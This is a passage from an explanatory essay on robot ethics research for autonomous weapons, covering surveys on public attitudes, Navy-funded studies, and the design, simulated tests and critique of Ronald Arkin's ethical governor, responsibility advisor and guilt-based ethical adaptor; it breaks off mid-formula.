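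Answers changed when the question named a job and did not mention killing. On average, 51 per cent then accepted an autonomous robot, with 85 per cent accepting one for reconnaissance, 73 per cent for sentry duty and only 30 per cent for crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin concluded that people would accept robots in jobs that involve less force. But respondents may have pictured something milder than the machines companies were building. An armed sentry has to decide whether an approaching stranger is an enemy, and South Korea already had a sentry robot that could fire by itself.

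Sixty-six per cent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and only 2 per cent wanted lower ones. Fifty-nine per cent thought an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, with support highest among the general public and lowest among policymakers. Moshkina and Arkin inferred that people cared more about a robot behaving ethically than about a human staying in control of it. The answers do not establish this, because someone could want a robot to be able to refuse to shoot and also want a person to approve every shot it fires.

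The questions about blame came closest to Sparrow's argument. Moshkina and Arkin asked how responsible various people would be for a lethal mistake. The table shows the share of respondents who answered "significantly" or "very significantly".

| Who is responsible | Soldier's mistake | Mistake by a robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86% | 89% | not asked |
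| Senior military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| The robot's designer | not asked | 40% | 71% |
| The robot itself | not asked | 18% | 41% |

Most respondents blamed senior officers and designers, the people Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame. Four in ten also held the robot itself responsible, which he thought made no sense, although just as many said it was not responsible at all. These answers do not refute Sparrow, because he was arguing about whom it would be just to blame and expected armies to blame someone anyway. The survey also asked about mistakes, whereas his imaginary aircraft bombed the surrendering soldiers on purpose.

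Arkin's project was based on the assumption that a robot that obeyed the laws of war would be an improvement, which the survey only partly supported. Respondents thought the clearest benefit of military robots was saving soldiers' lives, and 79 per cent considered this significant. But more saw a significant risk to civilians (67 per cent) than a significant chance of saving civilians (53 per cent), and 69 per cent thought robots would make wars easier to start. Software that checks individual attacks cannot address that last concern, which is about the decision to go to war.

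### The Navy's report on programming morality

The Office of Naval Research paid for a wider study at California Polytechnic State University, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). It examined how to program a robot to behave ethically, who would be liable for the harm it did, and what risks an army could accept in using it. The university released the report to the public in February 2009 (Cal Poly, 2009). Patrick Lin, who directed the group, said people were generally surprised to hear how large a role robots already played in the military.

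Lin and colleagues wanted to guide research on military robots, not to hold it back, partly to avoid a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. They noted that the Pentagon's roadmap for 2007 to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". They also had recent accidents in mind, including one in 2007 in which a semi-autonomous South African cannon malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers on its own side. They treated the goals Congress set in 2000 as binding deadlines and feared that these would encourage the military to rush.

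They accepted Arkin's view that a robot need not be morally perfect, only better than human soldiers. For simple machines, they thought it might be enough for designers to anticipate every situation and build in the right response, an approach they called "operational morality". They expected more autonomous robots to meet situations nobody had foreseen and to need "functional morality", the ability to assess moral considerations for themselves. Their report compared several ways of giving a robot this ability. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two leading figures in machine ethics, contributed to it.

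In a top-down design, programmers choose an ethical theory and write software that applies it. Popular discussions often started with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, as did *The ethics of robot warriors*, a trade-press article in GCN about Arkin's work. Lin and colleagues pointed out that the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so it is useless for a weapon. Rules can also conflict, and a robot may not know when one applies. For example, a robot that protects people from attack would have to recognise that a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier is trying to help him. Judging actions by their consequences avoids rigid rules, but a robot cannot calculate every result of an attack, and the calculation might favour something plainly wrong.

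In a bottom-up design, the robot learns, for example by receiving rewards for good behaviour. Lin and colleagues thought this worked best when a machine had one clear goal, whereas soldiers often have confusing or incomplete information. They therefore suggested combining rules with learning and aiming for good character, an approach philosophers call virtue ethics. The robot would acquire the traits of a good soldier, a "warrior code". They left the contents of the code as a question for later research.

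Until someone worked that out, Lin and colleagues wrote, programming a robot to follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement might be an acceptable substitute. These rules already existed in writing, and using them would avoid arguments about which moral theory was correct. Arkin was doing something similar for the Army. But a robot that follows the laws of war faces the same difficulty in recognising when each rule applies. Lin and colleagues conceded that telling combatants from civilians would remain a hard technical problem.

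Because of this problem, Lin and colleagues expected accidents to continue. They recommended long, rigorous testing, a gradual introduction, more work on who would be legally responsible, and more disclosure by the military about its plans. Testing could not remove all the risk, since nobody would know exactly what mistakes the first generation of robots would make until they made them. Lin and colleagues still rejected a pause in research, arguing that most of the dangers did not seem imminent and that ethicists could study them while engineers worked.

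### A larger Navy grant in 2014

The Navy returned to the subject in 2014, when the Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to a team from Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer, Georgetown and Yale (Tucker 2014, Defense One). That was about 15 times as much per year as the Army had given Arkin. The team wanted to give robots "moral competence". Its leader, the Tufts computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, described this in Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* as roughly the ability to learn, reason about, act on and discuss the laws and conventions that people tend to agree on.

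Arkin had begun with existing law, but this team also studied how people make moral judgements. Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* describes a planned system with several layers. A fast layer would flag ethically charged situations, the next would combine deduction with analogy, and slower ones would reason at greater length. The robot would also be able to justify its decisions to people in ordinary language. The grant paid for research on robots in general, not only weapons, and some of the project's publications dealt with care for the elderly.

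### The dispute over military money

Critics worried that this research would make autonomous weapons look acceptable. Lin and colleagues discussed a version of the objection that they attributed to Sharkey: a defence organisation could cite the ethicists and roboticists it was paying as a reason to go ahead, without any real plan to reduce the risks. Arkin's language gave critics some grounds for concern, because calling a program a "conscience" suggests much more than software that checks a list of prohibitions, and could reassure people about weapons that did not yet exist.

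Lin and colleagues replied that the military would benefit from taking ethics seriously, and that outsiders could easily tell if it was only pretending to by looking at how much it spent on ethics and whether it ignored the advice it received. They admitted that by then it might be too late for the people the military's robots had harmed. They also argued that without a sustained effort to build in ethical controls, there was little hope that the first autonomous robots would be adequate. Bertram Malle, a Brown researcher on the 2014 project, similarly told Brown University (2014) that if people build robots that interact with humans and make more and more decisions, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". Critics of autonomous weapons could agree with Malle and still object to building the robots.

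Arkin thought that armies were almost certain to use autonomous weapons, so researchers could do more good by working with the military. He respected colleagues who disagreed, such as Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist and Quaker who refused military funding throughout his career. He also admired Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had refused military money and criticised those who took it. But Arkin thought the defence industry had carried on regardless of Wiener, and that the confrontation had set Wiener's field back. He wanted instead to "put a rudder into the ship". His argument depends on his prediction that armies would use these weapons. If governments could agree not to build them, research that made them seem manageable might weaken the case for such an agreement.

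There is little sign that military funding bought favourable findings. Arkin took it only if he could publish freely, and he and Moshkina published results showing that most of their respondents rejected killing by autonomous robots. Lin and colleagues consulted Sparrow and Sharkey as well as Arkin. The sponsors may have had more influence on the choice of questions. Arkin's contract was for software that would govern a lethal robot, and did not require him to compare that approach with a ban.

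The Army's commitment was weak by the tests that Lin and colleagues proposed. It spent $300,000 on Arkin's project, a tiny fraction of the planned cost of Future Combat Systems. By the end of the project, the software had run only in simulations in Arkin's laboratory. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use it, and that researchers like him typically hand in their work and get "little or no feedback". But officials were still talking to him, which he thought might mean they wanted the research to continue.

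## 2007–2009: How the ethical governor worked

Arkin set out his design in a 117-page technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007). According to GCN, he first described every behaviour through which a robot could produce a lethal response, then wrote constraints on those behaviours based on the Geneva Conventions. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the report's conclusion, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a working prototype, tested on a simulated aircraft.

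The governor was one of four parts Arkin listed in his final report to the Army. Another was a way of designing each of the robot's behaviours so that it would never propose an unlawful attack. The third was an "ethical adaptor", which would restrict the robot's weapons after it had caused unexpected harm. The last was a "responsibility advisor", which, before a mission, would tell operators what they were answerable for. The governor received the most attention, probably because it was the part that would stop a robot from firing.

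### Between the controller and the weapons

Arkin built his robots on a "hybrid deliberative/reactive" architecture. The deliberative part plans ahead, for example by choosing a route or changing the mission when something goes wrong. The reactive part responds immediately to what the sensors detect, without planning. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of slides on Arkin's work for a Tufts University course, illustrates the reactive part with a robot that stops if it detects an obstacle and otherwise drives ahead.

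In Arkin's notation, a behaviour β takes a stimulus and returns a response. The stimulus is a pair (p, λ), where p is a category, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ is the certainty the perception software assigns to that category. Each category has a threshold τ. If λ is below τ, the behaviour returns the null response, ø, and the robot does nothing about that stimulus.

A robot runs several behaviours at once. One might keep an aircraft on its route while another steers it away from a hill and another attacks a vehicle. A single formula combines them:

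ρ = C(G × B(S))

S is the list of all current sensor readings, and B is the list of behaviours. G holds a weight for each behaviour, and C is a function that merges the weighted responses. The result, ρ, is the action the robot is about to take.

The governor intercepts ρ before it reaches the actuators, the parts that move the robot and release its weapons. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin and colleagues regarded the reactive part of a robot as an engine that produces behaviour, and wanted to set similar ethical limits on it. They called the governor a "bolt-on component" because engineers could add it even to a robot that did no planning. It was a deliberate bottleneck, meant to force "a second opinion" before the robot used lethal force.

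The formal requirement divides all the lethal responses a robot could make into two sets. Ethical ones satisfy every constraint that the designers have derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and unethical ones break at least one. The robot must never carry out a response from the unethical set:

for every ρ, ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>

If the controller proposes a lethal action from the ethical set, the governor lets it through. If the action is from the unethical set, the governor replaces it with ø. It then notifies the deliberative part, which can make a new plan, and tells the operator which constraint the attack would have broken. In a later paper, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also allowed the governor to substitute an acceptable action.

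This requirement covers only the harm a robot does by attacking. Doing nothing always counts as permissible, so a robot meets the requirement even if it watches a gunman kill villagers and never fires. The governor can only stop attacks and therefore can't make a robot protect anybody.

The alternative was to design behaviours that never propose an unlawful attack. Briggs explained it by extending the steam-engine comparison: "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!" Arkin wrote that his ideas for designing such behaviours were "initial thoughts" that needed more research. The 2009 tests therefore relied on the governor alone. Arkin and colleagues paired it with a controller that tried to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop. They said a real system would probably restrain the controller as well.

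### Rules stored as data

Programmers could have scattered the laws of war through the robot's code, but Arkin kept each rule as a separate record that people can read, change or switch off. The prototype's record for cultural property looked roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Short description | Ban on attacks near cultural property |
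| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings devoted to religion, art or science |
| Status | Active |
| Logical form | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

The software reasons only with the logical form. It uses the descriptions to explain to a person why it blocked or allowed an attack. Another field gives each rule's type, such as discrimination or proportionality, so that the software can apply the rules in order.

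Every rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions can come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, but obligations to use force come only from the rules of engagement. The laws of war go into the robot's long-term memory, which holds rules for every mission, and changing them requires "two-key permission". Orders for a particular mission go into short-term memory. The status field lets commanders activate the orders that apply to a mission and records when an operator has overridden a rule.

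### Turning sensor readings into evidence

Before the software can apply the rules, it has to describe the situation in the rules' terms. A component called the evidence generator receives the proposed attack, the sensor data, the mission's boundaries and any intelligence from outside the robot. It turns these into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission's orders permit attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts the statements on a shared list called a blackboard and recomputes the list every time the controller proposes an action.

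At this step the program turns uncertain measurements into definite statements. Suppose a commander sets the threshold for identifying a combatant at 90 per cent. A person whom the perception software rates 91 per cent likely to be a combatant is then identified as one, and the rest of the program treats that person the same as someone rated 99 per cent. If the ratings are accurate, about one in eleven people rated at 91 per cent will not be combatants. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt, so whoever sets the threshold before a mission has to choose a number.

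If the robot's certainty about a target fell below the threshold, it could move closer or look from another angle, and attack if it became certain enough. Soldiers under fire often lack that option. Arkin and colleagues also wanted to check identifications against intelligence from the Pentagon's worldwide information network. They had not yet decided how to combine this intelligence with the robot's own observations, but expected to use a probabilistic method.

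### The order of the checks

The governor applies its main procedure only while three conditions hold. The robot must have authorisation to use lethal force, there must be a military need for it, and a person must have accepted responsibility. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it does not attack.
2. The software evaluates every active prohibition. If even one applies, the robot does not attack. If the target was an enemy who has since surrendered or been wounded, the software reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. Otherwise the robot reports the problem, makes a new plan and continues its mission.
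3. The software evaluates the obligations. If none of them requires force, the robot does not attack and continues its mission.
4. If at least one obligation requires force, the software looks for a weapon and a point of release that would keep civilian harm within an acceptable limit. If it finds them, the robot attacks. If not, it holds fire.

The procedure printed in the 2009 report left out the possibility of failure at the last step, although the report's text described it. The later version of the procedure included it.

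The second step directly addresses Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, which bombed surrendering soldiers. If the robot recognised the surrender, the governor would suppress the attack, whatever goals had led the controller to propose it. Sparrow could reply that his aircraft chose for itself, whereas this robot cannot set its own limits. Arkin would probably have accepted that difference, since he wanted a machine that could not make such choices.

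The obligation check makes the robot more restricted than a human soldier, at least in principle. The law lets a soldier shoot an enemy combatant without an order, but Arkin's robot may shoot only if its orders require it. How much this restrains the robot depends on how broadly its commanders write those orders. In one test, the obligation was "Enemy convoys must be engaged", so the robot had to attack every such convoy in the kill zone unless something else prevented it.

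The two checks also treat missing information differently. If no order covers a situation, the robot holds its fire. But a prohibition blocks an attack only when the evidence shows that it applies. If a village clinic is missing from the map and the sensors do not recognise it, the software has no record of a medical facility near the target, so the ban on attacking hospitals does not block the attack. The safest default would be to require positive evidence that no protected building is nearby, but that would take much better information than armies usually have.

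### Choosing a weapon and where to release it

Arkin based the last step on Walzer's principle of double intention, under which soldiers must actively try to reduce civilian harm. The prototype did this by searching through the aircraft's weapons and the positions from which it could release them. It used invented figures for each weapon. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

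| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. Of the release positions from which that weapon would work, it discards any that would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", a total that includes damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly troops, and it chooses the position with the lowest total. The legal rule of proportionality does not count enemy soldiers' deaths as harm, so in this respect the software is stricter than the law.

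The software then checks whether that level of harm is acceptable, given how important it is to destroy the target. It looks this up in a table, where 1 is the lowest military necessity and 5 the highest:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the harm is too great, or every position breaks a prohibition, the software moves to the next most effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, the robot does not attack.

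Arkin and colleagues described the search as maximising the chance of destroying the target while minimising collateral damage. A program usually cannot do both, and this one prioritises effectiveness. It minimises harm among the release positions for each weapon it tries, but it stops at the first weapon that has an acceptable position, so it never checks whether a smaller, less effective weapon would do less harm.

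### The funeral

Both published tests took place in MissionLab, a robot mission simulator that Arkin's laboratory had developed. A simulated aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a fixed route in search of enemy soldiers and vehicles. It could attack them only inside two kill zones. The mission area contained no important targets, so the researchers set military necessity at 2, which permits only low collateral damage.

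In the first kill zone the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, a scene the researchers based loosely on a real event. The controller ordered an attack. The evidence generator recorded that the target was identified, was a gathering of soldiers, was inside the kill zone and was near a cultural landmark. The identification and the landmark together triggered the ban on attacks near cultural property. The governor suppressed the attack and reported which rule it had applied, without checking the obligations or searching for a weapon.

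This worked because somebody had classified a cemetery as a cultural landmark. The encoded rule is also stricter than the law it came from. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require attackers to spare religious buildings and historic monuments as far as possible, unless the enemy is using them for military purposes. The program's version drops that exception and extends the ban to any target nearby. A commander might welcome the extra caution, but it came from a programmer's interpretation of the law, and another programmer's interpretation might be less cautious.

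The governor also protected the cemetery rather than the mourners. If the same soldiers had held the funeral in an open field, the ban would not have applied, and the program would have gone on to look for an obligation and a suitable weapon. It might still have held fire because of the civilians present, but only if it had recognised them and the expected number of deaths had been too high.

### The convoy

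In the second kill zone the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. This time no prohibition ruled out an attack from the start, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applied, so the software began searching for a weapon and a release position.

The software started with the GBU-12, the most effective weapon against a convoy. The example figures gave this bomb a 1,000-foot radius of harm to combatants, so it did not have to land on the vehicles, and the software could shift the point of impact away from the buildings. It rejected one position as a breach of the laws of war because the hospital would have been inside the 500-foot circle of structural damage. It also rejected positions that would damage the apartment building, because harm to the many residents would have exceeded what the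 table allows for a target of low importance, although no rule protected the building itself.

The software eventually found a position that spared both buildings, but none that was certain to spare every civilian. The position it chose might kill the people in the taxi. The governor allowed the strike because the table permits low collateral damage at level 2.

The researchers presented this as a success because the governor had avoided the crowded building and kept the expected deaths low. It is less clear that the strike was a good decision. The aircraft also carried four Hellfires. By the example's figures, a Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, so the danger area is one ten-thousandth the size. Each missile had only a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, but if the chances were independent, firing all four would have had about a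 59 per cent chance of success and might well have spared the taxi. The software never made this comparison, because it had already found an acceptable position for the bomb. Under Walzer's principle, soldiers should make some sacrifice to reduce civilian harm, and accepting a lower chance of success seems reasonable for a target of low importance.

The aircraft could also have waited for the taxi to drive away, or left the convoy alone for the time being. The search covered weapons, targeting patterns and release positions, but not delay. This omission is surprising, because one of the main advantages of an unmanned aircraft is that it can wait without endangering a pilot.

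A building 600 feet from the impact would escape structural damage but lie well inside the 2,000-foot radius within which civilians may die. The expected deaths could have stayed low only if the hospital and the apartment building were more than 2,000 feet from the impact, or if the program counted people indoors as safe.

### Evidence from a simulator

These tests show that the software does what its designers specified. When given correct statements about a cemetery or a hospital, it applies its rules in the right order and suppresses an attack that breaks one of them. This was worth testing because the proposal had existed only on paper before 2009. But the tests do not show that a robot can obey the laws of war. The researchers wrote the scenarios, rules and weapon figures themselves, and the simulator supplied the governor with the facts about what was on the ground.

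Most of the difficulty in a real attack comes earlier, when a robot has to distinguish a funeral from a meeting or a taxi from a military vehicle. Arkin and colleagues called it "a major assumption of this research" that robots could identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty, which they thought would ultimately be possible. In the later paper, they conceded that accurate identification was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to outperform people eventually, with faster computers, a wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points.

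The ethical governor gets its information from the same perception software that identifies targets for the controller, whereas Watt's governor responded directly to the speed of the engine. If the perception software mistakes a wedding party for a group of fighters, the controller proposes an attack on fighters and the governor evaluates it as one. The governor can therefore check a proposed attack against the rules, but it offers little protection against factual errors unless outside intelligence contradicts the sensors.

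### Whether a table can settle proportionality

Sharkey's objection, that there is no common unit for comparing military gain with civilian suffering, applies to the prototype's table. The table avoids the problem by having people make the comparison in advance. They must decide whether a target rates 2 or 3 and what number of deaths counts as "low", and the software then only looks up the answer.

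A target's importance can also change within minutes, for example when a rocket launcher runs out of rockets, and a table reflects this only if somebody keeps updating the number. People use such ratings loosely. The researchers themselves described the mission's military necessity as "relatively low" when they introduced it and as "moderate" when they discussed the convoy. If "moderate" had meant 3, the table would have permitted medium collateral damage, and the apartment building might have lost its protection.

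The bottom row is harder to defend. At level 5 the table permits high collateral damage with no upper limit, so a commander who gives a target the highest rating removes the proportionality check. The prohibitions would still protect hospitals, but under the law no target is valuable enough to justify unlimited civilian deaths.

Arkin's best reply is that the values were, as the researchers wrote, "purely hypothetical". Armed forces could replace them, add a limit to the bottom row or use finer categories. Armies already use numbers this way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. A number written down in advance is also easier to criticise and change than a pilot's private judgement.

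The Iraq figure worked differently from Arkin's table, however. A more senior person had to reconsider any strike above the limit, and a commander still had to weigh the expected harm of any strike below it against the expected gain. In the prototype, nobody considers the particular case once a strike falls within the limit. The table would be easier to defend as an additional reason to refuse an attack than as a sufficient reason to allow one.

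### Whether obeying rules is ethics

The word "ethical" in the governor's name suggests more than a check for compliance. The governor stores its rules explicitly and reasons from them, so it resembles what Moor called an explicit ethical agent. But it cannot judge whether a rule makes sense in a new situation, or refuse a lawful action because it would be cruel. Half of its rules are orders from the army that owns it, and it will carry out callous orders as long as they are lawful.

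Walzer discussed the case of the poet Robert Graves, who as an officer in the First World War once had a bathing German soldier in his sights. The law allowed Graves to fire, but he disliked the idea of shooting a naked man and handed the rifle to his sergeant. Arkin's robot would hold fire in such a case only if somebody had written that exception into its rules beforehand. If its orders obliged it to engage enemy soldiers in that area, and firing would harm no civilians, the governor would let the attack proceed.

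Arkin's first answer, in a passage of his 2009 book that Briggs quoted, was that a robot could behave more ethically than human soldiers on the battlefield, not that it could be perfectly ethical. In the later paper, Arkin and colleagues also argued that compassion is "already, to a significant degree, legislated" into the laws of war, which protect civilians, the wounded and other people who take no part in the fighting. On this view, a robot that strictly follows those laws does show compassion, whatever happens inside it.

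The second answer is convincing as far as the law goes. A wounded soldier benefits equally whether the one who spares him feels pity or follows a rule. But following a rule does not help the man in the bath, because the law does not protect him. "Legal governor" would have been a more accurate name for the device, and using it would have done little to weaken Arkin's practical case. Lin and colleagues had similarly accepted the laws of war as a substitute for a moral theory, without claiming that they were one.

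The design also combines two kinds of moral theory, which makes it less crude than a list of rules. The prohibitions work like rights, since no military gain can outweigh them. Within those limits, the governor weighs consequences when it searches for a weapon. This structure follows the laws of war, in which discrimination is absolute and proportionality is a matter of degree.

Arkin thought that fairly simple logic was enough for such rules. The prototype used propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with words such as "and" and "not". He told Robohub, a robotics website, that the reasoning "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". The text of many rules is explicit, but how to apply them is much less so. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property takes one line, but it is harder to decide whether a cemetery falls under it.

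### Governors for other robots

Arkin wanted the design to be useful outside war. When Robohub asked whether it could govern service robots, such as personal care robots, he said he believed so, because the architecture was meant to be general. Arkin and colleagues likewise expected its ethical components to suit robots in homes and health care. They thought these settings would call for deontic logic, a more elaborate logic of obligation and permission, because nobody has codified how a good carer should behave as thoroughly as states have codified the conduct of war.

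The larger difference is that a care robot often does harm by doing nothing, such as standing by while a patient falls, whereas an armed aircraft breaks none of its rules by holding its fire. Arkin's laboratory had to deal with this when it later adapted the governor for a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face so that a carer misreads his feelings, which can strain their relationship. The new governor's rules specified when the robot should step in, rather than when it should hold back, as in the military version.

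## 2009: Assigning responsibility before a mission and simulating guilt after it

By the end of the Army project, Arkin's laboratory had built prototypes of the governor, the responsibility advisor and the ethical adaptor. The fourth part, which would have built the legal constraints into each of the robot's behaviours, remained a proposal that Arkin recommended in his final report to the Army.

### Signing for a robot

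The governor permits an attack only while a person has accepted responsibility for the mission. The responsibility advisor obtains that acceptance. Arkin and his students Wagner and Duncan presented it partly as an answer to Sparrow in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009). They agreed with him that someone must be responsible for using lethal robots, but not that this was impossible to arrange. They thought the problem was "solvable" if the software made the assignment of responsibility explicit.

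The advisor runs inside MissionLab, the simulator in which the laboratory also tested the governor. An operator goes through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identification number and the date of the latest training. A server standing in for the Pentagon's information network checks them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a library of missions that a superior officer has already approved. The screen gives each mission's history and offers a rehearsal in simulation.
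3. The software displays the mission's obligations to use force one at a time, in plain language, and the operator must acknowledge each before moving on. With each comes a set of case studies from the news, the laws of war that applied to them and a rating of their relevance.
4. The software displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator must accept these too.
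5. The operator types his name to accept responsibility for the mission. The software then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

Obligations get the closest attention because only they can justify force in Arkin's design. An operator who accepts one authorises the killing it covers. The explanation is therefore supposed to show why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot will decide who is a combatant and how it will keep its response proportionate. Operators learn the permanent prohibitions in training, so the software shows only the changes. The design also called for ethicists' verdicts on similar past missions, as "a second or third opinion".

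Arkin and colleagues wrote that "great responsibility" would also fall on whoever drafted the rules of engagement and whoever translated them into code. They wanted the software to confirm that only military personnel were in charge, since civilian operators have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations. The prototype was only partly finished, however, and the five steps end with only the operator's signature.

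To test the advisor, a member of the team played an inexperienced operator in two scenarios. One was the cemetery, based on a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters at a funeral. The advisor correctly showed that the robot was obliged to fire on the enemy but forbidden to fire near cultural property. The other recreated the Apache video that had helped turn Arkin towards ethics, in which the pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the duties owed to prisoners. The test showed that the right text appeared on the screen. It did not measure whether people who read the text obey the law more often, which the team was still studying in experiments.

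### Overriding the governor

An operator can overrule the governor in either direction, but stopping an attack is much easier than forcing one because it requires no explanation and no second person. Arkin described the stop control to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it".

To force an attack that the governor has blocked, two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must enter separate codes. The software displays every prohibition the attack would break, with an explanation of each, and the operator must tick them off individually before the software lifts them. It then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues wanted the report to go to lawyers in the US military and international authorities as well, because they expected this to make operators think harder. After such an override, they regarded the robot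 as an extension of the soldier rather than as autonomous, and they held the people who had overridden the governor fully responsible.

They included this option because of Walzer, who thought that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and carry the guilt for doing so. They thought only a human should make that decision. Even so, they called using the option "generally not recommended" and suggested that it might be wiser to leave it out, so that the system could err only by not firing. Omitting it seems the better choice, since the law makes no exception for desperate situations.

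The software combines the governor's decision and the operator's override as follows:

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

Logicians call this function "exclusive or". The override is hazardous because it reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator stops a permitted attack, and then a bus full of civilians arrives and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the second row of the table applies and the robot can fire. Engineers could avoid this by cancelling old overrides automatically, or by using two separate switches and always giving "stop" priority.

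### Whether a signature makes blame fair

The typed name does not answer Sparrow's objection that an army could always name an officer but could not justly blame him for decisions he did not control. If an army made a clerk sign for whatever a robot did, investigators could identify the clerk, but he would be no more to blame than before.

Arkin and colleagues' better argument was about control. Soldiers tried at Nuremberg could not excuse themselves merely by saying that they had followed orders. They also had to have believed that the act was permissible and the only reasonable thing to do. Because a robot's "beliefs" are written down where people can inspect them, responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it, who "controlled its beliefs". The argument does not cover robots that learn. Matthias himself had said that people can check and correct a machine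 whose facts and rules are stored as symbols. The team therefore kept neural networks and similar methods out of the ethical components, and allowed the rules to change only between missions, after the software had informed the operator.

Assigning responsibility before a mission is a good answer to Sparrow for the kind of weapon Arkin designed. An operator who accepts the order "Enemy convoys must be engaged" knows that the robot will attack convoys and that bystanders may die. If it kills the people in a taxi beside a convoy, it has done what he authorised. He is in much the same position as Sparrow's artillery officer, who is responsible for the shells that stray.

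The answer does not cover Sparrow's own example, an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. Arkin and colleagues thought Sparrow had weakened his case by neglecting the possibility of programming a robot with the laws of war. But Sparrow had allowed that robots might one day tell war crimes from legitimate force, and he was asking who would be responsible if such a robot committed a war crime anyway.

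Even with Arkin's weapon, blaming the operator is harder to justify when the robot mistakes a wedding party for fighters. The perception software is separate from the ethical components, and it may well have learned from examples in the way that worried Matthias. An artillery officer knows roughly how widely shells scatter. Arkin's operator, by contrast, reads how the robot identifies combatants, but none of the five steps requires the software to display how often it misidentifies them in the terrain where he is sending it. If nobody has measured that, he is accepting a risk of unknown size. He might deserve blame for agreeing to it, but the senior officers who approved an inadequately tested weapon would deserve more.

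Rank makes this worse, because a junior operator may find it hard to refuse a mission the commander has already approved. The operator's signature could then shift blame down the hierarchy. Recording the names of the commander and of the people who wrote and encoded the rules would help, and Arkin's wider design gave all of them a share of the responsibility.

Arkin and his colleagues wrote that it would be "naïve" to say the advisor would solve every problem of responsibility, and noted that courts already struggle to assign blame for human war crimes. In his interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin called building safeguards into the technology "the real responsibility question". Sparrow, however, wanted to know who would answer for the crimes that safeguards failed to prevent. Philosophers later argued over whether a commander can close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance.

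### Calculating guilt

The ethical adaptor responds to harm the governor failed to prevent. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) proposed using "guilt" to change a robot's behaviour during a mission. Guilt is a number that starts low and rises when operators or friendly troops criticise the robot's conduct, or when an attack does more damage than the governor predicted.

After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from sensor data, reports from commanders on the ground and other intelligence. For each type of damage, it compares this figure, d, with the prediction, d̂, and raises its guilt value if d − d̂ exceeds a set threshold. If the threshold for civilian casualties is zero, a single unexpected casualty raises the guilt value.

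The size of the increase comes from a model of human guilt that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck published in 2003:

logit(P<sub>ij</sub>) = a<sub>j</sub>(β<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)

P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that person i feels guilty in situation j, and its logit is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). The right-hand side is larger when the situation is more apt to cause guilt (β<sub>j</sub>) and smaller when the person has a high threshold for feeling it (θ<sub>i</sub>). Arkin and Ulam kept the right-hand side but treated the result as an amount of guilt instead of the logit of a probability:

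Guilt<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>j</sub>(β<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>), where β<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> σ<sub>k</sub>β<sub>jk</sub> + τ

- a<sub>j</sub> is a scaling factor for the importance of the mission. It was 1 for low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.
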